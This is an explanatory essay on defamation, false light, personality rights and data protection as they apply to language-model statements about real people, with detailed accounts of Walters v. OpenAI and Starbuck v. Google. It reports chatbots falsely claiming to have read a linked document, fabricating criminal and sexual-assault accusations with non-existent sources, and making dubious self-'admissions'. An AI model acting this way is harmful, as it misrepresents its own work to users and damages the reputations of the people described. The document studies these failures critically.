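# How Language Models Should Handle Claims About Real People: Lessons from Defamation, False Light and Personal Identity Law

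## What language models say about people, and the legal wrongs involved

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, as do AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. People use these systems to look up new landlords, job applicants and, quite often, themselves. The answers tend to be accurate for famous people, but for everyone else the systems sometimes make up crimes, quotations or prizes, or attribute one person's history to another person with the same name.

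The law had rules about false and misleading statements long before language models existed. The main ones are defamation, a US privacy wrong called false light, the rights of personality in countries such as Germany and Italy, and European data protection law. They determine when somebody must pay for a statement or correct it. Courts have also spent a long time working out what a careful speaker does before repeating something damaging, so their decisions are a sensible place to look for guidance on how a model should behave when a user asks about a person. That is a separate question from legal liability, however, and nobody developed these doctrines to answer it.

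### Two routes to an answer

A model can answer "Who is X?" from its training alone. In training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a vast collection of text well. The model then holds statistical associations rather than a file on each person, with many associations for people who appear often in the text and few for the rest. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives Richard Nixon's crimes as a case where a model can be both confident and right. For a little-known person, the model may fall back on a "best guess", meaning a correlation in the training data. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Lemley had been liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written academic articles about trade secrets, and he and his co-authors suspect that this association led to the false claim. Models also cite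 newspaper articles that don't exist when they invent crimes, because real reports of crimes quote newspapers.

Some of the mechanism is visible from inside. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the company that makes Claude describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads to the reply that the model lacks the information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a "known entity" signal, which suppresses the default and lets an answer through. An unknown name ("Michael Batkin") leaves the default in place. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" signal by hand, the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same misfire can happen without any interference, if the name is familiar from training and nothing else about the person is. On this account the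 people most at risk are the half-known: a local councillor, say, or the author of a few papers. The evidence comes from one small model, and Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, so there may well be other causes. (Training itself pushes towards guessing, since a model must always supply some next word.)

In the other route, software first searches for web pages that seem to match the question and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer from it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It helps when the model learned little about someone in training, since one good page can supply what is missing. But the answer then depends on whether the pages are about the right person, and on what the model leaves out when it summarizes them.

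Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, illustrate the first difficulty with a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth. One page gives 1963, for the basketball player; another gives 1956, for a professor; and a doctored page gives 1998. A good answer gives both real years, says whose they are, and leaves out the third. The team built 500 similar questions, and the best of the standard systems they tried, running on Llama 3.3 70B, matched the full correct answer at most 32.6% of the time. That score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the type of failure is still relevant. *AmbigDocs* (2024), the dataset they built on, uses the term "merged answer" for one form of it, in which a response combines facts about several entities with the same name without telling them apart.

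Condensing sources introduces errors of its own. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three "deep research" systems, in which several models search, take notes and write a report with citations. They checked a sample of sentences from each stage against the material that stage had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, passages copied from a single page were faulty 3.8% of the time, and summaries written across all the pages returned for a query were faulty 62.0% of the time. This comparison is a bit unfair, because a copied passage can only go wrong by losing its context, whereas a written summary counts as faulty if it invents something or lacks a citation. But the other two systems summarized single pages with fault rates of 0.9% and 14.9%, so combining pages does seem to introduce many of the faults.

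Omitted facts are harder to catch than invented ones because an omission leaves nothing in the text to check. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that a summary can be fully supported by its source and still be incomplete. This problem does not seem rare. In the research that *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) collects, model-written news summaries slant events through emphasis and omission, and summaries of scientific studies often lose the details that limit a conclusion.

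### Five sentences about one person

Engineers usually classify such errors by what the output contradicts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates output that conflicts with the supplied text from output that conflicts with the training data or with reality. This distinction is useful for someone repairing the system, but the person described will care more about how the output affects them, and a different classification is better for describing those effects.

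Tamsin Orrelby does not exist. Suppose, though, that she is a bridge engineer for a county council. In 2019 she told auditors that colleagues were signing inspection reports for bridges nobody had visited. The council suspended her while it investigated, found that she was right, and gave her the job back with an apology. Another Tamsin Orrelby, no relation, once went to prison for insurance fraud. A model might answer a question about the engineer with any of these:

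1. A fabricated crime: "In 2020 a court convicted Tamsin Orrelby of taking bribes from a bridge contractor."
2. A fabricated honour: "Tamsin Orrelby won the National Bridge Safety Medal in 2021."
3. An invented quotation: "Orrelby told a reporter, 'Most bridge inspections are a waste of public money.'"
4. A namesake's record: "Tamsin Orrelby, a bridge engineer, served four months in prison for insurance fraud."
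5. A true but lopsided summary: "The council suspended Tamsin Orrelby in 2019 during an investigation into falsified bridge inspections."

The crime, the medal and the quotation are fabrications, claims with no source, and are the errors to expect from the training-only route. The prison term is a conflation, because someone else served it. The suspension is a distortion, because every word is true but most readers will believe that she falsified the inspections. Retrieval makes conflation and distortion more likely, though either route can produce any of the five errors.

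*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes several real cases. A clickbait website quoted Binns, whom it called a professor at Cambridge, on whether robots can convey emotion as well as human actors. Binns teaches at Oxford and could not recall speaking to the site. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation. In another case, an AI system attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist to Jeffrey Battle, an aerospace expert with the same name. ChatGPT also named the Australian mayor Brian Hood as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. It stated Hood's guilt outright, whereas the sentence about Orrelby's suspension leaves the reader to infer guilt.

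### What each doctrine protects

Defamation protects reputation, the standing a person has in other people's eyes. In the United States the usual starting point is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Rhode Island court, in an opinion available on Justia, took its four elements from the second edition:

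- a false and defamatory statement about another person;
- publication of it to a third party, without a legal privilege such as the one that covers testimony in court;
- fault on the publisher's part, amounting at least to negligence;
- damages, unless the statement is of a kind that needs no proof of specific loss.

"Publication" here requires only one reader other than the subject. Lyrissa Lidsky, who is drafting the third edition with Robert Post, explained why in an interview with ALI (2026): if she telephones a man and calls him a criminal, he may be distressed, but nobody else's opinion of him has changed. The statement must also be one of fact, verifiable and materially false. However, US law also recognises defamation by implication, where true statements together suggest a false and damaging one, so the true sentence about Orrelby's suspension could still contribute to a claim.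 ALI's *Torts* page lists a section on defamation by implication in the chapter that the institute's members approved, subject to amendments, at their 2026 meeting.

The law distinguishes between degrees of fault. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, as when a newspaper prints an accusation without making the phone call that any competent editor would have made. Actual malice, a much stricter standard, means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with spite. As Post explained in the same interview, the US Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 that public officials who sue for defamation must prove actual malice, and later extended the requirement to public figures. A private person suing over a matter of public concern must show at least negligence.

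A program has no state of mind, so a court has to look for fault among the people who designed, tested and released it. Orrelby could argue that the company was negligent, perhaps because it did too little testing. If she writes to the company that the bribery conviction is false and the model keeps producing it, she can then argue that the company knew. Two lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) expect courts to treat inaction after such a notice as evidence of reckless disregard. In English law, by contrast, libel is a strict liability wrong, as Binns and Edwards note, so a claimant need not prove intention, although several defences remain.

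False light protects a person from offensive falsehood, even if it does not harm their reputation. The second Restatement, as reproduced in SeltzerWiki's *False Light and Publicity*, requires publicity that puts someone in a false light that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The speaker must have known of the falsity or recklessly disregarded it. Reaching one reader is not enough for this claim, and some US states do not recognise it at all, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *False Light*. The invented quotation might qualify if it reached a wide audience, because it has Orrelby sneering at the work she risked her job for. The medal probably would not, because few people would find it highly offensive.

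Two European rights protect faithful portrayal more directly. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Order of the First Senate of 10 November 1998*, held that the general personality right shields people from "skewed or distorted portrayals" that matter to the development of their personality. The right does not entitle people to be portrayed only as they see themselves. Under the court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980*, it also covers words falsely attributed to a person. A claimant must show a real effect on their personality or public image, and judges then weigh the claimant's right against freedom of expression. They usually allow true statements but not false ones. Schmitz-Berndt (2026), in *Freedom of expression only protected for deliberate statements of opinion*, reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in April 2026 that a wording may receive less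 protection if its author never intended what it conveys. The case concerned a newspaper, but the ruling could matter for text that no human composed.

Italy's right to personal identity protects a person's views, work and character from public misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the portrayal misrepresents them, but not that it harmed their reputation. A reader who agrees that inspections waste money may think better of Orrelby because of the invented quotation, but Orrelby would still have a complaint because she holds the opposite view.

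Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever controls personal data to keep it accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase anything inaccurate. The person affected must show that the data concern them and are wrong, but need not show damage to their reputation or that the error is offensive. Data protection law is therefore the only doctrine here that clearly covers the false medal example. It applies less clearly to the true sentence about the suspension, because each fact in that sentence is correct.

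Unlike defamation and false light, the right of publicity concerns the use of someone's name or likeness for gain, typically in advertising. The Restatement treats this interest as something like property, which the owner can license. An advertisement could infringe the right even if it described Orrelby with perfect accuracy.

### Liability and good behaviour

The company may well defeat a defamation claim over the invented bribery conviction in any of three situations. If Orrelby typed the question herself and nobody else saw the reply, there was no publication and so no defamation. If a stranger saw the reply but recognised it as nonsense, harm to Orrelby's reputation is hard to show. If she is a public figure, and nobody at the company knew that the output was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, there was no actual malice. But the model's sentence is the same in all three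 situations, and no careful speaker would have said it without a source.

The draft Restatement may give defendants another defense. Post says that a person publishes a defamatory statement only if they actually know the content of what they transmit, and no employee reads a chatbot's reply before the user does. The rule fits a library or a bookshop better than a company whose own product generated the sentence, but a defendant could try it. The invented medal is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but it could still harm Orrelby, because an employer who discovers that no such medal exists may decide that she padded her CV.

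A company can also be liable despite behaving rather well. In a 2009 English case over defamatory search snippets, the judge declined to treat Google as a publisher, partly because it had no simple way to keep the words from reappearing. Binns and Edwards think OpenAI would also struggle to guarantee that a false output never recurs, since filters on names are unreliable. They also doubt that the 2009 ruling would still protect anyone. If they are right, an English court could hold a company liable for an accusation that reappeared in new words, even if the company had tested its model, answered the complaint promptly and installed a filter.

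German law handles the difficulty by looking at what the speaker did and when. Under the 1998 order, a speaker who took proper care acted lawfully and owes no damages, even if the statement later turns out to be false. Once somebody has proved it false, the speaker has no legitimate reason to keep asserting it. This is closer than the US fault standards to a rule for what a model should say, check, qualify or decline to say. Henderson and colleagues take a different middle position. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability for AI speech, and want the law to encourage specific technical work that makes models more trustworthy.

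A developer can test whether a model behaves well without settling who would be liable if it doesn't. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, includes a check for "private person defamation". It addresses the risk that a user looks up a real person and gets prejudicial information that is partly wrong, though much of this information would never support a lawsuit. The models mostly refused to answer, but results varied with the language and the name. When a prompt assumed a lawsuit that had never taken place, the models almost always rejected the assumption, except in the one language tested that has little training text.

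## Walters v. OpenAI: an invented accusation that nobody believed

Mark Walters hosts two syndicated US radio shows about gun rights. In June 2023 he sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the founder of a gun-rights organisation was suing Walters for embezzlement. It was the first case of its kind against an AI developer, according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine such claims in US courts by June 2026.

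Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 without explaining her reasons in detail, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. Lawyers then questioned Walters and the journalist under oath. In May 2025, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which means she saw no factual dispute for a jury to settle. Much of her ruling depends on the answers Walters and the journalist gave.

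### The exchange

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF) sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigation of the group. Fred Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and sat on SAF's board, received a press release with a link to the complaint. He pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got back an accurate summary. Then he opened a new conversation and tried the link instead. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) follows the log of that conversation row by row:

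1. Riehl pasted the link and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents.
2. He pasted the link again, with no other text. ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by SAF's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it did not name. The attorney general had disappeared from the story.
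3. He asked whether it could read the link. ChatGPT replied that it could, and this time it named the defendant as Mark Walters.
4. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one.
5. He asked for news reports of the case. ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021.
6. Once he knew that the story was false, he asked ChatGPT to explain the mismatch. It replied that the document appeared to be "a genuine legal complaint" by Alan Gottlieb, SAF's founder, against Walters.

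Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no connection to the internet. The only information it had about the complaint was a web address containing SAF's domain name and the word "Complaint". Walters was a media spokesman for SAF, so an association in the training data may have supplied his name, as seems to have happened with Lemley and trade secrets, but nobody has shown this. The next day Riehl and Walters entered the same prompts word for word and could not reproduce the accusation.

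The evidence on whether Riehl believed the accusation is mixed. He knew at once that this was not the complaint he had linked to and that Walters had never been SAF's treasurer. But Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, cites Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that at one stage he was "clearly suspecting" Walters. Riehl also testified that he had stopped believing ChatGPT lacked internet access, because it had since claimed so convincingly to have it. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected ChatGPT was describing some other lawsuit, found in files the public could not see.

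The two accounts are compatible, because a reader can reject the idea that ChatGPT's text summarizes the document and still wonder whether somebody has sued Walters for embezzlement. Riehl searched for the accusation online and found nothing. The case number that ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. His business partner suggested asking Gottlieb, who told him that the accusation was made up. All this took about ninety minutes, and Riehl never published the story. Nobody believed the accusation by the end, but that is not quite true of the time Riehl spent checking it.

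### Would a reasonable reader take it as fact?

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff" (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC*, 2025). Such tests protect parody, fiction and obvious exaggeration. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed that the output stated facts about Walters "without attempting to verify it" (Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

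Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists the facts the judge relied on. ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the link, and the lawsuit was newer than anything in its training data. OpenAI had repeatedly warned of errors, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" answers before. He also had the real complaint and established within ninety minutes that the accusation was false, and the legal standard allows a reader "time for reflection".

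The step from "would check it" to "would not take it as a statement of fact" is hard to accept. People check a statement because they take it as a claim that might be true, and they have no such reason to check a parody. Riehl resolved his doubts by calling the supposed plaintiff, whom he happened to know, and not by reflection alone. On a motion for summary judgment, a court must view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, so the court should have given some weight to Riehl's testimony about his suspicions.

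Some of this has a decent answer. The test is how a reasonable reader would understand the statement, so Riehl's private suspicions need not decide it. Riehl was also a board member with the real complaint in front of him, which gave him unusually good reasons for doubt. The ruling is therefore much more convincing about Riehl than about chatbot users generally.

Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that Cason held the lack of defamatory meaning was enough by itself to decide the case. It also reports, probably mistakenly, that the claim failed for lack of publication. OpenAI raised that point only in a footnote and told the judge she need not reach it, and Goldman's account of the order lists meaning, fault and damages but not publication.

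### Fault

In a Georgia defamation case, negligence means falling short of the skill and care that members of the defendant's profession normally exercise. Plaintiffs usually need an expert to prove it. Walters had none, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that every large language model makes such errors and that OpenAI leads the industry in reducing them. Walters asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI denied it in a section of its own brief.

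His lawyer argued that releasing the system at all was careless. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* quotes the argument that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash" something that makes up falsehoods about people. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every error, however hard the developer had tried to prevent it. She found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care by working to reduce fabrication and giving users "robust and recurrent warnings".

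Her objection seems right, but Walters could have argued more narrowly that a careful developer would stop a model with no internet access from claiming to have read a web page. A ruling against that specific fault would not condemn every language model. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) had urged the court to look for faults of this kind. They wrote for a clinic at New York University's law school that supported neither side. They proposed using product liability law to judge a developer's design decisions before release, and agency law (the rules on responsibility for those who act on one's behalf) to judge its supervision afterwards. Whether OpenAI could have reliably fixed this fault in 2023 is a question for experts, and Walters did not have one.

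Goldman has a different worry about the negligence ruling. A company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts judge it by, so it will nearly always meet that standard, while a smaller developer may not.

Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on this subject, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters had objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT invented one. The objection is fair, because an invented scandal should not increase what its victim has to prove. But the claim would still have failed, because he had not proved negligence either.

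The dispute over malice was about what OpenAI had to know. Walters argued that it knew ChatGPT invents things, and he quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason wanted evidence about this particular answer. AEI reports that Walters had none to suggest that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer Riehl received was probably false. He had not contacted the company before suing, and nobody could reproduce the error. OpenAI would have had a much harder time on this ground if it had received a complaint beforehand, and a Delaware court later distinguished *Walters* in a case against Google in which the false claims continued after a warning.

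### Damages

At his deposition, Walters agreed that he was not claiming to have suffered any harm. OpenAI also produced text messages in which he told friends about the "massive" publicity the lawsuit had brought him. Given this evidence, he could not recover actual damages.

Two other kinds of damages remained. Georgia allows punitive damages for libel only if the plaintiff first asks for a correction, and Walters had not done so. He argued that asking would have been futile, since Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI had no way to take back a statement made in an earlier chat. He was probably right that a retraction would have reached nobody who needed it, but a complaint would have put OpenAI on notice and could have given it a reason to prevent a repetition.

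The law also sometimes presumes, without proof, that an accusation of crime caused harm. Walters relied on this rule, but a plaintiff must show actual malice to benefit from it when the statement involves a matter of public concern. He replied that a story seen by a single subscriber was not a matter of public concern. Cason disagreed and held that his admission ruled out presumed damages anyway.

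An English court might well reach the same result more directly. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that a claimant under English law must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader did not believe the statement.

### What a disclaimer can do

Cason relied on two kinds of warning from OpenAI. Some appeared whatever the user asked about. They were in the terms of use, on the log-in screen and directly below the text box, where Riehl could read that "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Others came up in the conversation and concerned this document, warning that ChatGPT could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped in 2021.

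A standing notice does not help a reader decide which answer to doubt. The same line appeared below the text box when ChatGPT summarised the pasted complaint accurately and when it invented a lawsuit. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions about people and 50 of the answers contain a false accusation. If a notice appears under all 1,000, the reader faces a 5% risk each time. Now suppose a warning appears under only 100 answers, including 45 of the 50 with false accusations. The risk is then 45% for answers with the warning and about 0.6% for those without it, so the reader can tell which answers most need checking.

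In Riehl's case, the need for such a warning was easy to detect, because no text from the link had reached the model. The refusal in ChatGPT's first reply was in effect such a warning, but ChatGPT then withdrew it. Musser and colleagues argue that a user might reasonably have dismissed the rest as made up if ChatGPT had not then claimed that it could read the document and later called the complaint genuine.

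American courts have often held that hedging an accusation does not neutralise it. Musser and colleagues cite a 1990 Supreme Court decision, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, under which adding "I think" to an accusation of a crime does not protect the writer from liability. They also cite a Georgia case in which a speaker denied that he was blaming the plaintiffs for an atrocious act, but the court held that the accusation stood. They borrow law professor Eugene Volokh's comparison with a newspaper, which could not protect itself from libel suits by stating on its front page that it sometimes gets things wrong.

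OpenAI cited decisions that had given weight to cautionary language. Walters answered that those cases depended on the wording of the statement itself, such as an opinion presented as an opinion, or a prediction that an audit "should prove" fraud. OpenAI's notices were generic, whereas ChatGPT had presented the embezzlement accusation as fact. This is a good reply to most of the decisions, but perhaps not to one from New York, which OpenAI described as involving a disclaimer about the accuracy of everything in a report.

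Musser and colleagues make the broader criticism that OpenAI cannot promote its tools as reliable and then argue that no reasonable person would believe them. They note that the company advertised GPT-4 as more accurate than its predecessor and later launched a search product. Some of this evidence fits the case poorly, since Riehl was using an older model and the search product did not exist until 2024, but the general criticism still holds. As AEI put it before the ruling, OpenAI's argument implies that users should treat ChatGPT's output as fiction for the purposes of defamation law, and few people who ask a chatbot about a lawsuit are looking for fiction.

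OpenAI replied that context matters and that it had supplied plenty. Its warnings "were repeated, prominent, clear, and specific", according to the court filing quoted in *ChatGPT Output Can't Be Defamation, OpenAI Tells Ga. Court* (Johnson, 2025). The terms of use told people to check the output. Nobody can review each answer before the user sees it, and a system that waited for review would lose most of its value. This reasonably answers anyone who demands a chatbot without errors, but it does not explain why the chatbot should claim to have read a page that it could not open.

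AEI argues that the ruling is good policy because it rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors, and pushes journalists to verify what they print. AEI adds that a victim would have better odds suing a newspaper that repeated the falsehood. That reasoning works for journalists, but an employer who asks a chatbot about Tamsin Orrelby, the imaginary bridge engineer, and then quietly rejects her application has published nothing, so she has no newspaper to sue.

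Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling on disclaimers goes. Benesch, a law firm, reads it as holding that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively ruled out any reading of the output as fact. If that is correct then, as Goldman observes, lawsuits of this type are pointless. The words "in Riehl's position" suggest something narrower, with the notices as one fact among several. Tedone also doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight as people come to trust AI more. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023, in a passage that Musser and colleagues quote, that hallucinations "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users stop checking. (A Munich court has had to consider how much checking Google can expect from readers of AI Overviews.)

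### Norms for the model

The exchange suggests that a model should not summarise a document it has not read. When Riehl pasted the link a second and third time, he gave ChatGPT no new information, so it should have repeated its first reply, ideally with an offer to summarise the text if he pasted it in. Pasting the text had worked in his earlier conversation. The same norm rules out the invented paragraph, the case number and the assurance that the complaint was genuine. Many chatbots can now open links, but pages sometimes fail to load and files arrive incomplete, so a model can still be asked to summarise text it has not seen.

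The judgment supports this norm only in part. Cason counted the refusal in OpenAI's favour, which gives developers some reason to want honest refusals. But she did so even though ChatGPT contradicted the refusal in its next reply, and OpenAI's expert listed "contradictions" among the red flags that showed the output was not factual. On this reasoning, a developer is better protected if its model refuses and then fabricates than if it fabricates from the start without contradicting itself. That is a poor principle for designing a model, and honesty is a better basis for the norm. "I have read this" was a false statement, and would have been even if the summary had harmed no one.

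A second norm is to state any doubt in the same sentence as the risky claim. If a model names someone as the defendant in a fraud case on weak evidence, it should say in that sentence that the evidence is weak. Cason did not require this, and she treated general warnings as part of reasonable care. The older cases come closer to requiring it, since the courts considered the accusation and its wording together, but they also show that hedging has limits. Walters compared ChatGPT to the neighbourhood gossip who starts with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". If ChatGPT had added that it could not confirm the embezzlement, it would still have spread an accusation with no source. A model should express doubt when an accusation has some source, such as a disputed report or an untried charge, and leave the accusation out when it has none.

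Suppose that a regular donor to SAF had typed the same prompts, but without Riehl's experience of ChatGPT, his copy of the complaint or his ability to call Gottlieb. The donor would still have been shown the notices and the first refusal, and a court might or might not have decided the first ground differently. ChatGPT's sentence about Walters would have been just as baseless, and the donor might have stopped giving because of it.

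## Starbuck v. Google: false claims that continue after a warning

Robby Starbuck is an American filmmaker and activist who campaigns against diversity programmes at large companies. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its chatbots had falsely attributed sexual assaults, a shooting and a criminal record to him, and had continued to do so after he complained. Starbuck says he had been warning Google for almost two years, whereas Mark Walters never contacted OpenAI before suing it. Starbuck's case is therefore a much better test of what a company must do once it knows that its system is producing a false claim about someone.

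On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's lawsuit. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), she took his factual allegations as true, as a court must at this stage, but added that she meant "no agreement with the truth of the matters asserted". Google did not argue that the statements about Starbuck were true. It also accepted, for this motion only, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, so the ruling does not settle that question.

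### The warnings and the 22 outputs

Starbuck gives this sequence of events in his complaint, also titled *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025):

- 13 December 2023: he learns that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, has described him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer, citing articles and books that do not exist. It has also generated arguments for executing him. He posts on X, tags Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and asks for a correction. A Google employee who knows two of the engineers contacts him, and he emails her the details.
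- 22 February 2024: two weeks after Google folds Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini, he posts again. A senior director at Bard starts following his account. Two days later the employee writes that she tried to help and has resigned.
- 31 July and 12 August 2025: his lawyers write to Google, whose legal support team confirms receipt.
- 14 August to 17 October 2025: Google's systems produce the 22 outputs he is suing over.

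Many of these outputs attributed accusations to other people instead of accusing Starbuck directly. In one, at least eight women had come forward, and in another, a former nanny had complained of abuse. Careful attribution does not help when the accusers do not exist. On 21 August someone asked Gemma, a model that Google offers mainly to developers, whether anyone had accused Starbuck of sexual assault. The answer called this "a very serious question" that needed "extreme caution and sensitivity". It then described an accuser named Brittany McPhail, with journal entries and therapy records to support her claim. Starbuck knows nobody of that name, and the news articles it cited do not exist.

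ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports a Google spokesperson's response that most of the claims concerned Bard and that the company had dealt with them in 2023. That does not fit the 22 outputs, which all date from 2025. The spokesperson also said that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading", which is true and may matter more than the point about Bard.

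The dates help both sides. Fifteen of the 22 outputs fall within nine days of the second letter, so Google can say that it had little time to act. That argument is weaker for the October outputs, but one of them contained a new story, in which Starbuck shot a man in a Nashville car park over a parking space. A letter about invented sexual assaults would not have warned Google about that. Starbuck's best example of a claim that continued after a warning is probably an accusation that the letters identified and that reappeared weeks later. The assault story of 1 October, for example, relied on the same non-existent *Rolling Stone* article as several answers from August. Adams could not tell whether the letters mentioned it, because neither side had given them to her.

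### A ruling about what is possible

In Delaware, a complaint survives if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", which Adams explained as possible, not probable. Federal courts set a higher bar by requiring a claim to be plausible. Google argued that courts should screen defamation suits more strictly to protect free speech, but Adams traced this idea to federal decisions and found no Delaware authority that clearly adopted it. Google also repeatedly claimed that Starbuck had to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Adams replied that he does not have to meet that standard until the parties have gathered evidence.

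The low bar mattered most for publication. Google objected that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs. He had alleged that they reached his children and colleagues, two people who approached him in 2025, and 2,843,917 users, a number that came from Gemini. One of the two was a woman who asked him whether the accusations were true, after her mothers' group had looked him up while deciding whether to support his business causes. The other was a stranger who believed he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Adams held that he did not have to name them yet. She then used the 2.8 million figure to infer that the listed outputs had reached somebody other than Starbuck.

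The two conversations may be hard to use at trial. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that the two people would probably have to testify, and that identifying them could be a problem. The complaint does not give the month of either conversation. If they took place before the letters arrived, they provide little evidence of what Google did afterwards.

Google also argued that Starbuck had drawn out at least some of the answers himself, which would "foreclose any claim for defamation". Mind Matters (2025), which quotes the phrase, mocks this as blaming people for asking the wrong question. Google's argument has a legal basis, since there is no publication if Starbuck was the only reader. Lauren Feiner of The Verge (2025) reports that Google accused him of "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and complained that he had not disclosed his prompts. The prompts could matter a good deal to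 liability, but they matter less to how a model should behave. The complaint describes several ordinary questions and at least one loaded one, about how many victims Starbuck had, and the right answer to all of them was that the model had no information about any accusation against him.

Google relied on *Walters* for its argument about disclaimers. Adams pointed out that the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties gathered evidence, so he knew which disclaimers the journalist had seen. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any, and Adams would not assume their contents because she could not determine "what disclaimer was presented to whom". Google also read *Walters* as requiring that a reader believed the accusation. Adams replied that Delaware has no such rule.

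She also noted that Google had cited no decision on whether a warning about errors protects a company accused of deliberate falsehood. It probably should not, because a reader who sees a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not learn that the company already knows this particular answer is false. Eugene Volokh writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that such notices cannot work as contractual waivers. This must be right when the person defamed is not the user, since a user who accepts the terms of service cannot waive someone else's claim.

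The remaining issue was actual malice, which Starbuck must show because both sides accepted for the motion that he is a public figure. Actual malice must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication, so knowledge somewhere in the company is not enough. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same 22 claims and reached the people who police the chatbots' output, and that those people might have done nothing when they could have acted. Google complained that Starbuck had not quoted the letters, but Google had not produced them either. Adams also declined to assume that the legal department was separate from the people responsible, since managing such a system is a team effort.

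The posts on X are weaker evidence because they concerned Bard and claims Starbuck is not suing over. Adams still considered them because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, and the two might share a design. She also counted the invented sources in his favour, which is less convincing. Courts treat fabrication as a sign of actual malice because a reporter who makes up a source knows he did so, but a model can make up a *Rolling Stone* article without anyone at Google knowing.

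Google also argued that Tennessee law required Starbuck to plead actual damage. Adams held that Starbuck's alleged distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough for now. Starbuck is seeking $15 million.

The ruling sends the case to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. That should give the lawyers the letters, the prompts and Google's records of how it responded. Six days after the decision, Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer recorded *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of the role of discovery and whether such suits could expose AI companies to a lot of costly litigation. Its summary calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive", and a federal court might well have dismissed parts of this complaint.

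### Gemini's "admissions"

Starbuck relies heavily on the chatbots' statements about themselves. He alleges that in September 2025 Gemini generated text attributing its false claims to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, rather than to a mere bug. Its answers also put the number of people misled at "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" and included a claim that it had raised the problem with Google, which had not acted. According to a later answer, Google's motive was "to silence a vocal critic of their censorship policies".

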